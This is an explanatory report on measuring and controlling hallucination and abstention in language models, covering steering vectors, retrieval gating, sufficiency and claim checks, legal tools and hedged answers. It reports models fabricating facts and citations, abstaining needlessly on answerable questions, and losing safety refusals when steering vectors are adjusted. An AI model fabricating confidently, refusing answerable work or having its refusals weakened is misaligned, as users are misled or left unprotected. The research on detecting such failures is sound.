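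The mechanism also helps explain a fabrication that nobody induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, so the familiar name probably suppressed the default refusal even though the model did not know the answer. Strongly inhibiting those features eventually produced a refusal.

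This seriously limits the use of familiarity as a control. A model can know who Karpathy is without knowing what he wrote, and a stricter requirement for familiarity would still favour questions about famous people over questions the model can answer. The Anthropic researchers also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They infer that they had found only part of the mechanism.

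Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature that relates more directly to errors. In ordinary text, it responds to statements that something is undisclosed or unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. In an older Gemma chat model with 2 billion parameters, it was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. That is better than the 0.59 from Gemma 3's activations, but the questions differ too much for a fair comparison. An operator who used the feature to screen out wrong answers would still lose many right ones.

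### Steering open-ended answers

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (November 2026) tested steering on replies that the model writes out in full. They used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, and built a separate vector for each of three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a lack of knowledge and a harmful request.

Each vector came from 64 pairs of prompts that differed in a single phrase. In one pair, the model had to say who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* in one prompt and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist, in the other. Vectors from these matched pairs had larger effects than vectors from two unrelated sets of prompts, which can also include differences in style and subject. Random vectors had no effect.

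Adding the vectors for ambiguity and missing knowledge in Qwen3-4B's middle layers made the model decline more of the questions it should decline, but also more of the answerable ones. In one example, the unsteered model confidently gave a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance, while the steered model noted in its reasoning that there were several such bills and asked which one the user meant. The effects were nearly the same with reasoning switched on or off.

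That makes it unlikely that steering works only when the model has to choose a digit. But Itai and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, so we can't tell from their results whether steering makes the model withhold the wrong ones. Questions about invented novels also can't be used to test a threshold, and neither can AbstentionBench. The test questions came from the same templates as the vectors, and the researchers say they did not test new kinds of questions or larger models.

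Steering also works on models that answer questions about images, but its effect depends on the layer and on the images used to build the steering vector, which an operator would have to choose by trial and error. *TRAPSBench* (2026) reports that steering at one layer raised abstention on control questions from 25% to 57% in a Gemma model, from 16% to 50% in a LLaVA model and from 11% to 60% in a Qwen model. In Gemma, steering did nothing at layer 17 and worked best at layer 35. Vectors built from images with hidden objects had a large effect, while vectors built from chaotic scenes had almost none.

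### Side effects on safety

The three vectors that Itai and colleagues built overlap. Subtracting the vector for harmful requests made Qwen3-4B more likely to invent facts. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unsteered model answered that it didn't recall such a character, while the steered model named an actress who does not exist. Steering with the vector for missing knowledge also changed how often the model refused harmful requests. Itai and colleagues warn that an operator who tries to reduce needless abstention could accidentally weaken safety refusals.

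Anthropic's persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, carry a similar risk. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists the three traits in the original work as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To build the hallucination vector, researchers prompt a model either to make things up or to avoid doing so, have another model judge the replies, and subtract the average activations of one group of replies from those of the other. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method at every layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the process can start from only a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector as the model writes should suppress the trait.

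Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, measured the side effects of subtracting the hallucination vector in three open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. The judged level of hallucination fell below 6% in all three. The Qwen models' replies stayed coherent, but Llama's coherence score fell to 40% at the strongest setting. A model that no longer writes sensible text may well score low on hallucination, so a low score alone is poor evidence of control. The score also does not count correct answers, so it does not measure how many were lost.

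In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues added the hallucination vector while fine-tuning models on data that encourages fabrication, so that the models had less need to learn the trait themselves, and then removed the vector. The table compares models trained without the vector to models trained with it at full strength. Attack success is the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that the model complied with.

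| Model | Attack success, no vector | Attack success, full strength | Hallucination score, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% | 70% |

The vector changed how the models handled harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in handling harmful requests occurred with the vector at less than half strength, when the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the effect on harmful requests.

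The side effect was mostly welcome here. The training data had made the models more compliant with harmful requests, and the vector may simply have counteracted that. On a second safety test, though, the Qwen models still complied with between a quarter and two fifths of unsafe requests. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but drops of 39 to 85 points in all three models are unlikely to be chance. An operator who adjusts a hallucination vector should expect refusals to change too, and needs to test them separately.

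### Who can use steering

An operator can steer a model only if they can change its activations, which in practice means running an open model on hardware they control. Customers of a closed model send and receive only text, so they cannot steer it unless the developer offers that option. The developer can steer the model and could let customers choose the strength.

A steering strength is not a probability, so an operator can't tell from a strength of 1.5 how many answers will be right. They would have to measure accuracy at each strength on graded questions, and probably repeat this for each new model. They could instead use the same questions to set an external threshold. Anyone with access to the activations could also train a probe on them and apply that threshold to the probe's score.

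Steering needs no extra queries, and a steered model can ask for clarification or explain what it doesn't know, while a threshold can only replace the answer with a fixed reply. It might also help when a model abstains too rarely no matter how the operator words the prompt. But Gemma's results are discouraging for the company with the drug-information line. At the most cautious setting, callers would get an answer a third of the time, and about four in ten of those answers would be wrong.

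## Making answers depend on retrieved evidence

The methods so far all depend on what a model has memorised. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplements this by searching a document collection or the web and adding the passages it finds to the prompt. A model that could only guess at a drug's maximum dose can then take it from the manufacturer's leaflet.

Retrieval alone doesn't stop a model from answering when the search finds nothing useful. Retrieval gating makes the system's next step depend on a test. The test can determine whether the system searches, or check whether the passages it finds are enough to answer from and whether they support each claim in the answer.

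Suppose a caller asks the drug-information line for a child's highest safe dose of a rarely used drug. The system might answer from memory without searching. It might find a leaflet that lists only adult doses and answer anyway, or find the child's dose and misstate it. A gate that prevents one of these failures does not prevent the other two.

### Whether to search

Early work based the decision to retrieve on how well known the subject is. Mallen and colleagues showed in 2023 that retrieval helps with less popular facts, which models struggle to recall (cited in Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, *DeclineCraft*, 2026). A system can therefore search only when the subject is obscure. But a model can be familiar with a name and still lack the fact in question, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with someone else's paper.

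*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) describes two other methods from 2023 that rely on the model itself. FLARE decides when to search based on the model's confidence as it writes. Self-RAG trains the model to produce special markers that indicate whether it needs more information.

With the Gemini 1.5 models, Google offered developers a setting called dynamic retrieval, which estimated how much a search would help with each prompt. The system searched only if the estimate reached a threshold set by the developer. Below the threshold, the model answered from memory, so the setting controlled whether the system searched but not whether the model answered. From Gemini 2.0, search became a tool that the model decides when to use.

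Yona and colleagues argue that a good confidence signal matters more when a model can search. Without that signal, the model has no basis for judging when its memory is enough, or how far to trust a passage that contradicts it. Benchmarks tend to hide this weakness because they grade only the final answer, so a model that looks everything up can score as well as one that searches only when its memory isn't enough.

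Training can also make unnecessary searching a habit. *SAAS* (2026) reports that when developers reward a search model only for correct final answers, it quickly starts searching by default, even for questions it could answer from memory, and the share of redundant search steps rises towards 50%.

### When more searching reduces abstention

Unnecessary searches cost money and may also make a model answer when it should abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned the future, some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some were ambiguous, such as a question about the capital of Georgia, which could mean the country or the US state.

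With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate dropped from over 60% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from about 53% to 50%. Search therefore improved accuracy substantially and, for most of these models, reduced correct abstention only slightly.

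Prompting more than made up for the loss. Correct abstention averaged 50% across six models with search. It rose to 60% when the prompt included a statement that abstaining was acceptable, and to 63% when the prompt included examples of abstaining. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points in both cases.

The retrieved passages mattered more. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant passages indicated that a question had no answer, and 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Passages indicating that a question has no answer are rare because people mostly write down what is known. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore treat an unanswerable question as one that needs more searching.

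Thakur and colleagues found that one search usually helps. They wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after the cutoff dates of the available documents and, as far as they could establish, the models' training data. One question is how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the available pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. A correct reply states that the information is missing. Denying that copper horse armour exists counts as a failure, because neither the pages nor the model's memory can establish that.

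One study tested 27 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 40 configurations. A single search raised correct abstention in 38 of them. Letting the model judge its own evidence and request up to two more searches then reduced correct abstention in 30 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%.

The two studies' results differ for the first search, probably because their questions differ. A model can notice what is missing from a page that lists every other kind of horse armour, but it won't find a page explaining that a question about Georgia is ambiguous. The results are more alike for further searches. Xie and colleagues also saw correct abstention fall as they allowed one model, o4-mini, more searches.

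A model can judge its search results useless and keep searching anyway. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents (models that choose their own next step) a search tool that the researchers could set to return irrelevant text. The agents whose judgements were recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On most of the other questions, they searched until they ran out of steps.

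Stating a stopping rule in the prompt worked partly at best. The rule did work when the researchers put it in the harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its searches. After five useless results, the harness removed every option except answering. Every model then succeeded more often with the failing source, and the stopping point stayed the same when the researchers doubled the allowed number of steps. As with confidence thresholds, a program applied the rule more reliably than the model did.

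But this rule forces the model to answer instead of abstaining. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was forced to answer after five useless results, it got 114 of 284 questions right, so about 60% of its answers were wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in a quiz app. The company with the drug-information line could instead have the harness reply "I don't know" after five useless results.

### Whether the evidence is sufficient

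A passage can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error was named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant to this question but doesn't answer it, while a passage saying the room was at CERN does.

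*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if and only if the text supports some plausible answer to the question. A system can check this on live questions because the check doesn't require knowing the right answer. Text that leaves several answers open is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille does.

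Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, judge whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer each of 115 questions that people had already labelled. With one worked example in the prompt, it agreed with the labels 93% of the time. They then looked at how five models behaved on the 45% of questions whose text was insufficient.

| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions |
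|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% | 50% | 40% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 62% | 15% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 54% | 37% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 73% | 19% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 10% | 56% | 35% | 22% |

There were only about 52 such questions, so each one changes a model's score by about 2 percentage points, and the models date from 2024. Still, four of the five models were wrong on most of the questions they chose to answer. With sufficient text, the same models gave wrong answers 3% to 25% of the time, so good retrieval doesn't eliminate errors.

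Two striking figures from this research need careful interpretation. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without retrieval and on only 18.6% with it. Joren and colleagues present this as a loss of caution, but the questions appear to be from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and the retrieved text was sufficient for 77% of them. A perfect system that relied only on the text would therefore have abstained on only about 23%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval did not find enough information, and these are probably harder.

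The obvious gate withholds every answer when the text is insufficient. On standard benchmarks this would be expensive, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of those questions correctly. They knew some answers already, guessed some yes-or-no questions correctly and filled small gaps from memory. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency check with the model's confidence, using logistic regression to estimate

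P(error) = σ(a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency)

where sufficiency is 1 or 0, and graded questions supply a, b and c. The system withholds the answer when the estimated risk is too high. This is an external threshold with an extra input, and the operator can set it anywhere.

Adding sufficiency as an input raised Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered by over 10% at the strictest settings on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose by over 5% when it answered around 70% of the same questions. The input made no difference for Gemma on a harder set called Musique, where the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero.

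Training the model to abstain worked much worse. On Musique, Joren and colleagues replaced a fifth of a small Mistral model's training answers with "I don't know". In one version, they did this only where the text was insufficient. The model abstained on 11.8% of questions before training but only about 2% afterwards, evidently because the other four fifths of the examples had taught it to answer.

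A sufficiency check can also trigger another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a separate checker compares the question with the passages and a draft answer, lists what is missing and has the system search for it. Google presents the extra searches as a way to avoid both guesses and needless "not found" replies. The product answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even when it had to pick the right collection of documents out of four. The announcement gives no abstention rate for unanswerable questions and mentions no threshold for developers to set. Given how extra searches affected abstention in DeclineCraft, an operator should measure that rate before relying on the product, although a separate checker may do better than a model judging its own evidence.

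Gates can also be too strict. In a third of one commercial product's failures in pilot runs for *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), the product abstained even though the retrieved text contained the answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) found the same fault in models, including a large Qwen model that declined 12% of the questions it had enough evidence to answer.

### A gate in front of the answer

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that blocks an answer when its combined support is too weak. It uses three scores between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree, P is the overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased one, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate computes a support deficit

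S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and replaces the answer with an abstention if S is above 0.55. An answer therefore gets through when A + P + C is at least 1.35.

In one test, Hintsanen gave three OpenAI models 100 questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as a fabrication. The table shows how often the models abstained. In the combined version, either the model's own refusal or the gate could block the answer.

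| Model | No safeguard | Instruction to abstain | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The instruction worked only if the model followed it, which GPT-3.5-turbo often didn't, while the gate worked for all three models. But the gate can still let an answer through when there is no evidence. C is then zero, but the answer passes if A and P add up to 1.35, for example if all three samples agree and P is 0.35. A fabrication that the model repeats consistently can pass this way, which may explain the few answers that got through.

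A stricter rule would block every answer for which the search returned nothing. No prompt or confident wording could get an answer past it, because the rule depends on the search result and not on the model's estimate of its own knowledge. This is the firmest control over fabrication that any of these methods offers. But it covers only empty results, and a search engine nearly always returns something. The system then has to judge whether the retrieved text answers the question, and that judgement can be wrong. When the search does return nothing, the rule also blocks correct answers that the model could have given from memory.

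Conflicting sources were the gate's main weakness. Hintsanen wrote ten questions, each with two contradictory sources, where the right response was to abstain. Seven answers each from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed the gate. The models picked one source and repeated its answer consistently, using words that appeared in the text. The lowest scores among these answers were about 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26, which still add up to more than 1.35.

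Telling GPT-4o-mini to abstain prevented all of its errors on these ten questions, but it also led the model to abstain unnecessarily on one of ten answerable ones. Hintsanen concludes that the two safeguards complement each other, but the evidence is thin. On the full 50-question test, the two GPT-4o models each scored 98% whether they had the instruction alone or both safeguards, and GPT-3.5-turbo improved from 94% to 96%, a difference of one question. All three models are old, and Hintsanen wrote the questions by hand and tried only one threshold. The combined version also needs about 22 queries per answer.

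### When the source is false

A single false source is harder to detect than a disagreement between two sources. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context includes passages that support a wrong answer, so even a perfect sufficiency check would not stop that answer.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured this with three small open models. In one example, Setiawan took a passage that identifies the singer of a song as Tami Lynn and changed the name to Anne Archer. Setiawan then put the altered passage in the prompt with four others that didn't contain the answer, and instructed the models to use only the supplied text and to abstain if it was not enough.

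The models answered at most 3% of the time when the passages did not contain an answer, but 41.6% of the time when one passage contained a false answer. Of those latter answers, 63% repeated the false name or number and 3% were right. Asking the models to first reason about whether the passages were sufficient made little difference.

In a sense the models followed their instructions, since the text contained enough information to answer. To catch the error, a system needs something to compare the passage with. Setiawan had the models answer each question again without any text, and withheld the original answer if the two conflicted and the second had reasonably high confidence. That cut the answer rate to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers, because a model's answers from memory are often wrong when the source is right.

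A less strict version used a separate model to check whether any passage contradicted the answer given from memory. It kept more of the correct answers but failed when the model's memory and the altered passage contained the same error. Neither check can help with facts the model has never learned, which are the ones for which an operator most needs retrieval. For those facts, the practical safeguard is to choose the documents carefully. A drug company's approved leaflets, for example, are safer than the open web, whatever check the operator uses.

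### Whether the source supports the claim

Even when a source is accurate and contains enough information to answer the question, the model can misread it and give a false answer. A claim check splits the finished answer into separate statements and tests whether the source cited for each one supports it. An operator can set a program to remove the statements that fail or to withhold the whole answer.

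*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used such a check to grade models. Its 950 opening questions covered law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The models being graded had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge then looked for the source, read its full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source didn't support it. For programming, the judge instead checked the whole reply for invented packages and functions.

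| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research papers | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

Search cut the average failure rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by under a third for GPT-5.2, but about a third of what the judge checked still failed. Both models are about a year old. The failures include true statements with the wrong citation as well as falsehoods. The judge agreed with human graders on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two people agreed with each other on 92.5%.

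For research papers, Fan and colleagues also separated bad references from unsupported content. (One claim can fail in both ways.)

| Model | Bad reference | Content the source doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6% | 52% |

With search, the models rarely cited papers that didn't exist, but they often attributed claims to real papers that didn't support them. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they may have had to rely on a title or summary. A check that only confirms that a reference exists would pass most of these errors, and readers may trust the misattributed claims more because the links work.

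A claim check could catch many of them, but like any automatic judge, it makes mistakes. If it is wrong about one decision in eight, as the comparison with human graders suggests, it will let through some unsupported claims and remove some supported ones. The operator can make the check stricter by requiring an exact quotation for each claim. A program can compare the quotation with the source without any judgement, but it can't tell whether the quotation supports the model's conclusion.

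### Legal research tools

These failures are well documented in law because courts publish them. Vendors began selling legal research tools that retrieve real cases, and marketed some as free of hallucinations. In a preregistered study, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested commercial tools, including products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models. The 58% comes from a different study, so the comparison is rough, but retrieval probably helped a good deal, though not enough to justify marketing the tools as free of hallucinations.

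The remaining errors are often hard to see. A check for invented citations would miss the kind that a public defender describes in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). Asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the Westlaw and LexisNexis assistants might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says."

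More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings that relied on a Westlaw AI tool. The filings' author admitted copying legal propositions from the tool without checking them. A public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations had reached 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts can't show whether the tools are getting worse, since more lawyers use them each year and many of the errors may come from ordinary chatbots.

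HalluHard reused legal questions from the Stanford study, which makes it the closest thing to a follow-up. Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on them from 45% to 33% but left GPT-5.2's about the same. GPT-5.2's rate without search ranged from 26% to 34% depending on how much reasoning it did, with no steady trend, so a 2-point difference means little. These are general-purpose models with web search, and the rates are per claim rather than per query, so they don't indicate how often today's specialised tools fail.

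*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even an accurate citation can be the wrong authority. A case supports a legal claim only if the jurisdiction, date and type of proceeding are right. A vendor could automatically check that a cited case exists and block the answer if it doesn't, and this would work almost perfectly. Checking that the case supports the claim requires a judgement about meaning, and checking that it still applies requires up-to-date records of later rulings. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, which would leave the final check to a person.

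## Speculating when asked and saying so

A threshold or a gate usually either gives the user an answer or withholds it. Neither outcome suits a researcher who has asked for hypotheses. Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which the wording of each answer matches the model's internal uncertainty about it, so the model can still offer a guess, marked as a hypothesis.

If a model has 60% confidence in each of its answers to 100 questions and 60 are right, withholding them all loses the 60 right answers, and asserting them all produces 40 fabrications. If it instead marks each answer as a guess, for example by writing "possibly 1961", the user gets all 60 right answers, and the 40 errors are guesses rather than fabrications.

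The user still reads 40 false statements, however. Marking them helps only if people treat a marked guess differently from an assertion.

Yona and colleagues think faithful hedging is a more realistic goal than eliminating errors. A model would have to close the discrimination gap to avoid every error without losing right answers, and that may be impossible. Faithful hedging only requires the model to put into words a confidence that engineers can already compute from it.

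### Measuring whether the wording fits

The measure compares two numbers for each assertion. The first is how consistently the model gives the same answer. An engineer asks the question k more times and calculates

confidence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict the assertion)/k

"1961" and "4 August 1961" don't contradict each other, so they count as agreement. The second number is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the assertion judging only by the wording of the reply. Another language model estimates this. Then

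faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

where the average runs over all the assertions in the reply. Say a model gives 1961 as someone's year of birth, and 4 of 10 repeated answers contradict it, so its confidence is 0.6. If it wrote "She was born in 1961" and the wording suggests 95% certainty, its faithfulness is 0.65. If it wrote "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" and a reader would take that as 60%, its faithfulness is 1.

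A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by stating every answer without hedging. The summary measure therefore groups answers by confidence and gives each level equal weight. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. Models mostly sound certain even when their repeated answers conflict.

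The 0.5 baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, since the gap is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. But by the same formula, a model that attached the same fifty-fifty hedge to every answer would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, higher than the leading models, even though the hedge would give the user no information. Anyone who uses the measure should also check that decisiveness rises with confidence.

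### Objections to faithful hedging

A model might learn hedging phrases without using its confidence. Yona and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and the way developers would teach hedging makes it likely. Text from the internet seldom expresses doubt, so developers have to supply examples. "I'm not sure" may or may not be the right reply in an example, depending on what the model knows at that moment, and its knowledge changes during training. An example that expresses doubt about a fact the model knows teaches it false doubt. Moon's results give some reason for concern, because OLMo 3 learned to abstain just as well from another model's confidence as from its own.

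Researchers are working on tests for this. Some tests plant a concept in a model's activations and check whether the model reports it. Others compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, or use games in which a model does better by acting on its own confidence.

Faithful hedging also does not prevent an error that the model repeats every time. If a model gives the same wrong dose in ten answers out of ten, its confidence is 1, so it scores well for stating the dose without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. They are not rare, since many of the wrong answers that Phillips and colleagues drew from Qwen3-4B hardly varied between samples. For the company with the drug-information line, these may be the most dangerous errors, because nothing in the wording would prompt a caller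 to check.

A third difficulty is that the same level of doubt can have different causes. "It depends on what you meant" and "I don't recall" call for different responses from the user, so a single confidence score isn't enough to choose the right hedge.

The commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal doesn't cover creative work, and that in a long text a model can mark one date or one line of code as uncertain without hedging the rest. That answers the complaint about clutter, but developers still face pressure to make models sound decisive. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Cutting empty caveats is sensible, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't easily tell an empty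 caveat from an accurate one, so such feedback could lead developers to remove both.

### Setting the boundary of a guess

Faithful uncertainty doesn't give an operator a setting to adjust, since the wording depends only on the model's confidence. An operator could add a setting by using two external thresholds instead of one. With a recalibrated probability for each answer, a program could release answers above 90% unchanged, label those between 50% and 90% as guesses, and replace the rest with "I don't know". A research assistant might label everything below 90% as a guess and never decline, while the drug-information line might not release guesses.

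This lets the operator control all three kinds of reply, and the label doesn't depend on the model's choice of words. But both thresholds would be wrong for unfamiliar questions, just as a single threshold was when Moon moved it from TriviaQA to PopQA.

### From an exact date to a decade

A model can also handle doubt by being less specific. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, by Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, presents a method that makes an answer more general until it is likely enough to be true. For example, a model that leans towards Los Angeles when asked for the largest city in the United States might answer "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer.

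In an invented example, someone asks when a bridge opened, and the operator's program puts the question to the model 100 times. The answers are 12 May 1932 (22 times), other dates in 1932 (16), other years from 1930 to 1934 (31), years from 1935 to 1939 (15) and years outside the 1930s (16). The program starts with the most common answer and widens the date range from there.

| Answer | Samples it covers |
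|---|---|
| 12 May 1932 | 22 |
| 1932 | 38 |
| Between 1930 and 1934 | 69 |
| In the 1930s | 84 |
| I don't know | 100 |

"I don't know" belongs in the last row because it rules nothing out. Abstention is then just the vaguest possible answer.

The number of samples an answer covers isn't the probability that it is true, so the operator needs graded questions to connect the two. Suppose these show that answers covering at least 80 samples are true 75% of the time, and that answers covering at least 60 are true 60% of the time. An operator who wants 75% accuracy gets "in the 1930s", and one who accepts 60% gets "between 1930 and 1934".

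The program widens the answer by adding the nearest alternatives, which aren't always the most common ones. If a model mostly dates Brexit to 2020, the program adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a short span of years is easier to describe. A language model picks the alternatives and writes the vaguer claim. Jiang and colleagues had to tell this model that the collected answers were the beliefs of an error-prone person, because otherwise it often wrote a claim that didn't cover the false ones.

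When a language model makes a claim vaguer, the new claim may not contain the more precise one, so the method doesn't assume that vaguer is always safer. It tests each candidate threshold on the graded questions and keeps those where the data rule out an excessive error rate at a chosen level of certainty. Like other conformal guarantees, this one applies to the average over similar questions, not to any single answer.

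Jiang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with GPT-4o writing the claims. On SimpleQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy stayed within the guarantee and close to its lower limit, so the answers weren't much vaguer than necessary. Llama's accuracy on SimpleQA could exceed GPT-4o's 38.2%, but the comparison favors Llama because only GPT-4o had to supply the exact answer.

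A true answer can be too vague to be useful. In one real example, the model was asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born. Its first answer, Kiev, was wrong, and so was the next version, a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. The third, "a major cultural and historical center of Ukraine", was right but would be little use to a biographer. Jiang and colleagues measured how much information the answers carried and found that it fell steadily as the threshold rose.

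The full procedure takes a lot of computation, with 100 samples per question and several calls to a second model. Jiang and colleagues therefore used 3,770 of its rewrites to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite single claims at a requested confidence, from "guess" to "certain". In tests on biographies, the untrained model did not consistently follow the requested level, and the trained versions followed it better. An operator could use the confidence level as a setting, with one extra query per claim.

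This method passes the tests of response and target better than any stated threshold did, at least on questions like the graded ones. But it doesn't produce speculation. "It opened in the 1930s" is a flat assertion, and the user never learns that the model's best guess was 12 May 1932. A historian who could check that date in an archive in five minutes would find the guess more useful than the decade. The method also works much better for dates and places, which have natural wider categories, than for questions like the highest safe dose for a child, where the caller can't act on a range.

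### Requesting a level of factuality

Long answers raise a different problem because they can be partly true. A biography, for example, may contain 30 statements of which 20 are true. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to follow requests such as "Output information you deem 90% confident". They count this request as met if at least 90% of the separate facts in the reply agree with Wikipedia.

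The researchers had Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, write biographies without requesting any level of accuracy. GPT-4 split each biography into single facts, and Mistral judged each fact true or false, which gave a P(True) score. The researchers then removed the lowest-scoring facts one at a time until the share supported by Wikipedia reached the requested level, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. They repeated this for levels from 10% to 100%, producing 3,302 training examples covering 450 people. Together, the examples show how the model's own text should shrink as the request becomes stricter.

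The table gives the share of test biographies that met the requested level. The test covered 183 other people.

| | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no request in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Untrained, with the request | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained, with the request | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Requesting a level of factuality had no useful effect on the untrained model. After training, average factuality rose with the requested level. Nearly a quarter of the biographies at the strictest level contained no errors, compared with none before training. At similar levels of factuality, the trained model also gave slightly more facts than the untrained one.

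But the model missed the target more than three quarters of the time at every level in the table. Gong and colleagues correctly describe the result at 90% as a relative improvement of 130%, but this is a rise from about 10 biographies to 23 out of 183. At 80% the gain is about five biographies.

The last column also shows a fault in the setting. Every biography that is 100% correct is also at least 80% correct, so an operator who wanted 80% would have succeeded at least 23.6% of the time by requesting 100%, but only 18.7% by requesting 80%. Gong and colleagues write that frontier models also fail to follow such requests, but their results are all for Mistral-7B, so newer models may do better.

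Even if a model met its target, readers could not tell from the text which facts were wrong. In a biography that is 80% correct, that would be one fact in five.

### Marking individual claims

Wu and colleagues have the model attach a confidence to each step of its answer, along with a short reason for any doubt. The operator sets a threshold t, and the interface highlights every claim whose confidence is below t. It doesn't remove any claims, which matters in mathematics because later steps depend on earlier ones.

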